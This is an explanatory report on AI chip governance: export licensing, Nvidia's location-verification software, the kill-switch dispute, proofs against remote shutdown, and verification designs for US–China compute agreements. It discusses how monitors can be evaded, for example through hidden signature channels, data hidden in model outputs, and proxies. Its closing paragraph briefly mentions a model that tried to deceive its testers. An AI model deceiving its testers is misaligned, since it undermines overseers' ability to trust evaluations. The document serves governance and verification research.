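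On 16 November, the Commerce Department separately issued an interim rule on Chinese AI developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centres (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Companies now also need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. These licences are legal permits for a shipment, and the chips don't check them.

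### Nvidia's software and its objections

Nvidia opposed compulsory mechanisms. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes the company's slogan: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Eastland reports that an industry group Nvidia belongs to had also called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

In 2025 Nvidia announced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. The software, now called Fleet Intelligence, reports the temperature, power use, faults and location of a customer's GPUs. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it estimates location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. TechSpot reports that the software can't disable a GPU or change its behaviour.

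On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require the software at "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide that *How to Catch a GPU* cites from Epoch AI. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers to check that chips are where they should be.

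A technical post from Nvidia describes how the software checks a GPU's integrity. An open-source program on the server collects signed measurements of the GPU's firmware and sends them to Nvidia, which compares them with its reference values and returns a pass or fail. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The post doesn't explain how the software establishes location. The security of the location check depends on whether the GPU itself answers the timed challenge, because an owner can edit the program on the server and run it on a different machine.

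Because the program is open source, spying through it should be easier to detect, but the program doesn't reveal what the GPU's own firmware can do. A pass shows that the GPU is running the firmware Nvidia intended, which does little to reassure a buyer who distrusts Nvidia.

### The backdoor dispute

China raised that worry in the summer of 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. In the quoted statement, the regulator named no experts and gave no technical evidence. Still, American think tanks were openly discussing such features. IAPS wrote that regulators might one day lock chips remotely if they were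 in restricted places.

American critics worried about security for other reasons. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that tracking features would give hackers a new way in, that smugglers could route the signals through proxy servers, and that lawful companies would bear most of the cost. Hoefer added that a chip's location reveals little without context, since a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or a customer with ties to China.

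A proxy can fool software that looks up an internet address, but not a check that times a reply only the chip can produce, because the detour delays the reply. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out that this delay enlarges the area where the chip might be, and that an unexpectedly large area is itself suspicious. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that they would still deter large projects, which would have to fake the location of thousands of chips.

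Hoefer's point about context is stronger, and the November rule on rented computing power implicitly reflects it. The burden on lawful firms is also real, though some may welcome a way to prove their honesty. Martin quotes an executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, who complained that already-screened customers faced a new layer of compliance. The executive would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped get approval.

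Whether the mechanism gives hackers new ways in depends on how well it is built. Extra code that handles messages from the internet adds risk, but a proof that this code never leaks the key or writes outside its own memory would reduce that risk considerably. Some sites might avoid an internet connection altogether, because Huizenga's amendment also counts periodic on-site audits as a chip security mechanism.

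The Center for AI Safety Action Fund overstates the Act when it says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The passage it quotes says only that the Act doesn't require them. Huizenga's amendment has the same limitation and leaves Commerce's powers under other laws intact. The text therefore doesn't assure foreign buyers that the chip lacks a shutdown command.

### Could a proof reassure buyers?

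Nvidia could try to give that promise itself, by publishing a proof that nobody can shut its chips down remotely. The specification would resemble the definition of key secrecy, which compares two devices that differ only in their secret. Let $x$ be everything the owner tells the chip to do, $m$ all other messages that reach it, and $\text{run}(x,m)$ the chip's results together with the time at which each appears. Then for every $x$, $m$ and $m'$,

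$$\text{run}(x,m)=\text{run}(x,m').$$

The times matter because slowing a chip to a hundredth of its speed is nearly as effective as stopping it. The specification would have to allow a small tolerance, since receiving a message might slightly delay a calculation.

A chip programmed to stop on 1 January 2028 would satisfy this formula, because it would stop regardless of which messages it received. The specification must therefore also require the chip to keep working as long as it has power and cooling and its parts aren't faulty. Each exception has to be defined carefully. For example, chips have to shut down when they overheat, so a hidden command that falsified the temperature reading would act as a kill switch.

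The proof would then have to cover every component that can stop or slow the chip:

- the start-up code and the firmware on all the GPU's control cores, not only the one that checks signatures
- the circuits that set voltage and clock speed, and the test and debug modes
- the update process, which must install nothing without the owner's consent
- the driver on the server, and any management processor that can cut the power

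Firmware updates are the hardest problem, because a proof applies to one version and the next could contain a shutdown command. Owners would have to recheck the proof before each update or stay on the old version, with its known security holes. They would also need the source code, a reproducible build and evidence that the silicon contains no hidden trigger, so Nvidia would have to publish much of what it now keeps secret.

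An operating licence makes this theorem false, because the chip stops when the authority withholds a renewal. A weaker theorem could state that the balance of licensed hours falls only when the chip works, and that no message can reduce it. The exporting government could then refuse the next licence but couldn't switch off a chip during a crisis. With 2,000-hour licences, a buyer who renewed early would always have weeks of warning, and one who kept a few unused licences would have months.

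Either theorem could be useful to a cloud company in Malaysia or the Gulf, which already depends on American suppliers and mainly wants to know that a hacker or an unannounced policy can't suddenly stop its machines. China's regulator has less reason to be satisfied. It would have to trust that American-designed chips matched the published design, and it may prefer domestic chips whatever Nvidia proves. The US government could also still withhold spare parts, repairs and future updates without using a hidden command.

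## Use in agreements between rival states

An export control only has to satisfy one government, but an agreement between the United States and China would have to satisfy both. The inspecting party must believe that the device's reports are accurate, and the inspected party must believe that they reveal nothing else, because the data centre may hold model weights, customers' messages or military work.

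Each side therefore needs its own theorem. Let $w$ be everything that happens in the data centre, $f(w)$ the agreed verdict, such as "below the compute limit", and $\text{out}(w)$ everything the inspecting party receives, including the time it arrives. The inspecting party needs a proof of correctness:

$$\text{verdict}(\text{out}(w))=f(w)\ \text{ for all } w.$$

The inspected party needs a proof about information flow, similar to the one for key secrecy:

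$$f(w)=f(w')\;\Rightarrow\;\text{out}(w)=\text{out}(w').$$

A device that always answers "compliant" satisfies the second formula but not the first. A device that gives the right verdict satisfies the first formula, but it violates the second if it hides a few bytes of the weights in unused space at the end of the message.

Even the signature on a report can leak secret information. In 1978 the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviets needed signatures that the Americans couldn't forge. Simmons's *The History of Subliminal Channels* (1998) recounts that such signatures could carry a hidden message. Some methods allow many valid signatures for the same text, and the choice among them can encode information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The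 specification for a guarantee processor should therefore require a method that allows only one valid signature per report.

### Instruments for nuclear inspections

Arms control specialists distinguish between authenticating and certifying an inspection instrument. The inspecting party authenticates the instrument by satisfying itself that the readings are trustworthy. The host, which owns the warhead being inspected, certifies that the instrument is safe and does not reveal secrets.

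These tasks conflict. The host is reluctant to certify an instrument that the inspectors have handled alone. Once the instrument has been near a warhead, the host won't let the inspectors take it home, because it may contain secret readings. One solution is to build several identical units. The inspectors choose at random which one to use on the warhead, and take another one apart at home. A guarantee processor would pose the same problem after a year beside a frontier model.

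An information barrier takes a detailed measurement but shows inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light. In the UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, British and Norwegian engineers built one together. It checked for weapons-grade plutonium without displaying the gamma-ray spectrum, which might reveal details of a weapon's design. The barrier's electronics still have to process the spectrum, so both sides have to trust them.

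*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) describes a prototype built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The processor's designers could not have expected it to be used for inspecting warheads, so a hidden back door for that purpose is very unlikely. It has only about 3,500 transistors, and its features are 8 micrometres wide, nearly 300 times the 28 nanometres of the chip on which the Bochum researchers missed three alterations.

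Glaser, Barak and Goldston went further in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), with a method in which the inspectors' detectors never record the secret in readable form. Neutrons pass through an object onto a grid of detectors. Suppose that detector $i$ should count $c_i$ neutrons behind a genuine warhead. Before the inspection, the host secretly preloads that detector with $N-c_i$ counts. If the object lets through $c'_i$ neutrons, the detector ends at

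$$(N-c_i)+c'_i=N+(c'_i-c_i).$$

A genuine warhead therefore gives about $N$ everywhere, so the inspectors see a flat pattern and learn nothing about its shape. The preloaded counts vary randomly in the same way as real ones, so the noise is also the same everywhere, about $\sqrt N$. If $N$ is 5,000, chance typically moves a reading by about 71, and a fake that changed a reading by 400 would stand out.

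The host could preload a set of detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors also need a warhead they believe is genuine, perhaps one picked at random from a deployed missile. They choose at random which preloaded set goes with which object. A set prepared for the fake would show a pattern if it ended up behind the genuine warhead. A host that cheats has an even chance of escaping detection in one round, and about one chance in a thousand after ten. The 2014 work relied on simulations. Philippe and colleagues demonstrated the principle with metal cubes in 2016.

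### Where the comparison fails

The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* cites decades of nuclear agreements with Russia as evidence that adversaries can make deals without trust. This evidence is valid but limited, because those agreements mainly restricted missiles, bombers and launchers, which are large and fairly easy to count. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

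The warhead protocol also depends on a reference object, because inspectors check whether one warhead matches another. There is no reference workload that every permitted AI workload should match, so a rule about AI has to define which workloads are permitted, and that definition is difficult to write.

The 6502 is also slow, running at about a million clock cycles a second. Even if it could process a byte every cycle, an interlock would need 900,000 of them to keep up with one H100's NVLink traffic. Such old processors could still do small, slow jobs, such as comparing the verdicts of two guarantee processors or counting the signatures on an update.

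Leaks are also harder to contain. Anyone who copies a model's weights needs only chips to run the model, whereas building a warhead from a stolen design still takes plutonium and a factory. An inspection device with a fast connection to the outside could leak the weights in a few hours.

### A joint acceptance procedure

Two governments could combine the checks on code, circuits and chips as follows:

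1. They agree on one specification, containing both theorems and the exact format of every report. Each side then tries to design a harmful device that would satisfy it.
2. Each side checks the proofs on its own computers with its own proof checkers, and confirms that the theorem is the agreed one.
3. Each side compiles the firmware and produces the chip layout independently, and they compare the files bit by bit.
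4. Representatives of both watch manufacture and choose devices at random, some for use and some to take apart.
5. Both are present when the chosen devices create their keys, and both certify the public halves.

The first step needs more than mathematicians. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) mentions suspicions that America's National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. In one, Dual_EC_DRBG, the suspected back door was in the constants the standard prescribed. Even an implementation proven to follow the standard exactly would have contained any such back door. If the other side's experts questioned every unexplained design choice, they could catch such a constant.

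A trusted design could come from three sources: an existing design that both blocs review, a new one that they develop together, or overlapping parts from each bloc. The first would probably work best for firmware, software and the guarantee processor's logic, because engineers can verify these after someone else has written them. The blocs would probably need to develop the enclosure together from the start. If cooperation fails, each bloc could supply its own enclosure as well as its own processor, with one enclosure inside the other. In one example, this raises the extra cost from 5 per cent to 10 per cent of the system's cost.

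Each bloc could also make the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would have a strong reason to make them hard to open. Aarne and Petrie reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor, because its maker might build in a way to restrict the other side's chips.

One proposal for manufacturing is to use equipment that inspectors have to unlock before it can produce a different design. Each finished processor would go to a randomly chosen testing laboratory not run by its maker, and each customer would receive a random mix of devices, so a saboteur couldn't easily steer a bad batch to a particular data centre.

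About one device in 1,000 would also undergo detailed testing. If an attacker had altered 1,000 devices, this would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one, provided the test recognised the alteration. Sampling is unlikely to catch a single altered device. This matters most to the inspected party, because one such device may be enough to steal a powerful model, as Aarne and Petrie note. That party needs a further safeguard, such as control over every cable through which the device can send data.

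### Who controls later updates

In Aarne and Petrie's basic arrangement, a few approvers, probably major states or groups of states, each hold a signing key. All of them must sign any change to the rules. Each version of the rules expires after a set time, such as three months, and a device locks when its version expires. A smaller number of approvers can extend the current version, so that no single approver can shut down the world's chips by refusing to sign.

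Choosing the number of required signatures involves a trade-off. If an extension needs signatures from $e$ of $m$ approvers, any $e$ of them could publicly accept a stricter version, then secretly extend the old one for their own use. Any $m-e+1$ could stop every chip by refusing to sign. These two numbers add up to $m+1$, so making one abuse harder makes the other easier. With three approvers and two required signatures, any two approvers could do either.

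Aarne and Petrie also suggest storing each approver's signing key in a guarantee processor. This processor would number everything it signed and refuse to approve two versions for overlapping periods. They leave the details to later research, but the program should be short enough to prove correct. The program would also need a safe exception for urgent security patches, which have to replace a version before it expires.

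Aarne and Petrie also discuss weighted voting, in which a change needs $k$ of $n$ votes. A state can block changes alone if it has at least $n-k+1$ votes. (They give the number as $n-k$, which is one too few. If three votes out of five pass a change, a state with two can't stop the other three.) They expect major states to insist on a veto, since the others could otherwise approve a rule that slowed down the chips or models one country relied on. The governments would also have to negotiate how many votes each gets.

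### Designs without a mutually trusted chip

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid needing a chip that both sides trust. A gateway device on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world would compute fingerprints of the traffic and send only those to the inspecting party, while the owner keeps the data. The inspecting party could later choose some fingerprints and require the owner to submit the matching data to a protected facility, which would check whether declared work explains it.

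Each processor in the gateway needs to be trusted by only one side. The other side watches that processor's output through a passive optical splitter, which sends part of the light down a second fibre. The owner can therefore recompute every fingerprint and confirm that the inspecting party received nothing else. Like the warhead protocol, this arrangement relies partly on physics, so the parties have to trust the electronics less.

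The gateway must also stop the owner from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. Internet packets contain fields that a sender can fill more or less freely, so the gateway overwrites them with random numbers that both sides helped generate. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the owner could encode a message in the gaps between packets.

The largest remaining leak is in the AI model's answers. Small rounding differences prevent exact replay, so the owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token even if an auditor recomputed the answer. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each would leak 40 million bits a second, enough to export a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues think exactly repeatable inference could prevent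 most of the leak through answers, and note that DeepSeek has released software for it.

Verified code would be most useful in the part that overwrites packets. This program has to track thousands of connections, and its output should depend only on the permitted data and the shared random numbers. An information-flow proof could establish this for every sequence of connections. Proof is less necessary for the fingerprints, because the owner could hold back each one until the owner's own computer had confirmed it. Without this check, a processor could send a 32-byte encryption key in place of a 32-byte fingerprint, and the owner would notice only after the key had been sent.

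The gateway is still only a design. It would block results from leaving the data centre but wouldn't prevent undeclared work inside, and it relies on guards and inspections to rule out hidden radios and other connections.

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a larger system that includes such network taps. Inspectors would record all the traffic as fingerprints, then rerun random samples of the work on isolated computers supplied by both sides and compare the results. The system is meant to be deployed within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10 per cent, and ideally less than 1 per cent, of the cost of the monitored hardware.

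Cankaya proposes that each side distrust any processor it didn't make itself, even after inspection, and any software it didn't write, unless that software can be formally verified. Formal proof would therefore allow both sides to run the same software. This would also help with what Cankaya calls the attribution problem. A mismatch might result from cheating, a bug or a cosmic ray, and mistaking one for another could wreck the agreement. If two governments run different programs, any mismatch could also come from a difference between the programs. Running the same verified program on their own machines would let them rule out most such differences and look for a hardware fault or a false declaration.

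Cankaya also argues that checking only the total amount of training computation would not catch covert development, so the system is meant to identify every pass through a model. A reader of the LessWrong version, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute*, replied that a defence needed soon should use rough workload classification as an early warning. The better approach depends on the agreement, because a compute cap needs only a reliable count, but a list of approved models requires evidence about which model ran.

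*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related scheme that measures how well permitted computation predicts each output. The better the prediction, the less room the output has for hidden results. The owner could rerun this computation in an enclosure controlled by the inspecting party, or the inspecting party could rerun it in one controlled by the owner. A zero-knowledge proof could replace either arrangement.

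The Oxford proposal, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025), combines simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres with a separate data centre that both sides have verified. This concentrates trust in the shared data centre. Confidential data would go there for checking, and only the agreed result would come out. Harack and colleagues think verification of AI work in data centres is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort.

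A shared data centre would benefit greatly from a formally verified kernel and a formally verified program that releases the results. The governments would also have to specify which tests are permitted, as well as the format of the answers. A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but an inspecting party that could choose its own tests might ask about a different bit of the weights each time, so a million answers would reveal up to 125 kilobytes of the weights.

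| Design | What both sides have to trust | Main difficulty | Best use of verified code |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexHEG | Guarantee processor, interlock and enclosure | Years to put into new chips | Start-up, updates, encryption and monitoring |
| Gateway device | Optical parts and guarding of the site | Secrets hidden in the model's answers | Overwriting packet fields |
| MIRI system | Inspectable analogue parts and guarding of the site | Distinguishing faults from cheating | Shared software for rechecking work |
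| Oxford proposal | The jointly verified data centre | One leak could expose everything inside | Separating programs and releasing results |

The quicker designs may also take longer than hoped. *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, cites an assessment by the engineering firm Amodo Design of 17 pieces of work that taps and recomputation require. Only four were active, and most of the others had not started or were behind schedule. An anonymous software project is a weak source, but the assessment fits Cankaya's description of a field with too few people and no shared plan.

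### Chips outside the agreement

None of these designs can monitor a chip that its owner hasn't declared. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a company. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to known types of owner or are probably traceable, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

Large hidden facilities are easier to find than small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment looks out of place on a building of that size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that inspectors could find most sites of 10,000 chips or more if nobody tried to hide them. It doesn't rule out that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could go undetected.

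10,000 undeclared H100s could perform $10^{25}$ FLOP in about a month, and 100,000 could perform $10^{26}$, so a strict cap could fail even if every declared chip reported perfectly. The estimate of what inspectors can find rests mainly on one satellite study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find more.

Aarne and Petrie propose using chipmakers' records to take a census of existing chips, then registering and inspecting those that can't be fitted with flexHEG devices. They would probably exempt gaming GPUs, because a state would struggle to gather large numbers of them unnoticed. If chips needed operating licences, a government that falsely claimed to have lost some couldn't keep using them for long.

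Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, of which one uses security features in the chips, two use attached monitors and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a violation, and the chances were fully independent, at least one would succeed about 95 per cent of the time. The approaches that depend on people are particularly valuable because they can reach undeclared chips, where formal proof doesn't help. Baker and colleagues stress that many of the technologies still have to be built and tested.

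### Power and the incentive to cheat

Whoever holds the signing keys in an enforced agreement has power over everyone who uses the chips. Aarne and Petrie would limit this power with a permanent set of basic rights. For example, small clusters with slow connections could always run anything, regardless of later updates. Engineers could try to prove that no signed update can remove those rights. The code protecting those rights would also have to be permanent, so nobody could fix a mistake in it. Aarne and Petrie think a first version of flexHEG probably couldn't include such a feature.

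An agreement that only verifies compliance gives the key holders less power than one that enforces rules through the chips. Chip owners know what they disclose and can refuse to disclose it, although their own government may punish them for refusing. Aarne and Petrie also consider this kind of agreement more stable. If one side leaves, the other can respond at once. Under enforced rules, a state that had secretly found a way to unlock its chips could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

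Whether states would keep either kind of agreement depends on what they expect to gain by leaving. Aarne and Petrie model this as a race between two blocs. In a simplified version, keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth $v$, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first to leave would win with probability $p$, provided that a catastrophe of probability $c$ doesn't happen first, leaving pays when

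$$(1-c)\,p\,v>1.$$

With $p=0.75$ and $v=1.5$, a risk of catastrophe above 11 per cent is enough to keep both governments in the agreement, close to the 10 per cent Aarne and Petrie give for their model. But the result depends heavily on $v$: if a government values winning at three times the present balance of power, the risk has to exceed 56 per cent. Better verification can reduce $p$ by exposing a cheat sooner, but it has little effect on how much a government wants to win.

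### The US–China talks of autumn 2026

After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the White House announced a US-China dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both.

The dialogue had begun by 11 November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what these would be or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi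 and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. That commitment would be very hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, and Aarne and Petrie ask how an inspector could know that a military system's approved chip wouldn't be swapped for an unrestricted one in wartime.

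The published accounts of these meetings mention no inspections, shared instruments or other means of verification. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allowed, though he saw some value in the dialogue as a way to build confidence. The dispute over chips continues. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American export restrictions and reports that the leaders are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

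Verification could start small, with the incident channel. Aarne and Petrie point out that a government might want to warn others that one of its models had tried to deceive its testers, but a rival could suspect a trick to slow it down. A signed record from a trusted device could show that a particular model behaved this way in a particular test, without revealing the model. Only the computers used for testing would need such devices, so the two governments could try a joint acceptance procedure on a few machines before agreeing to any limits.
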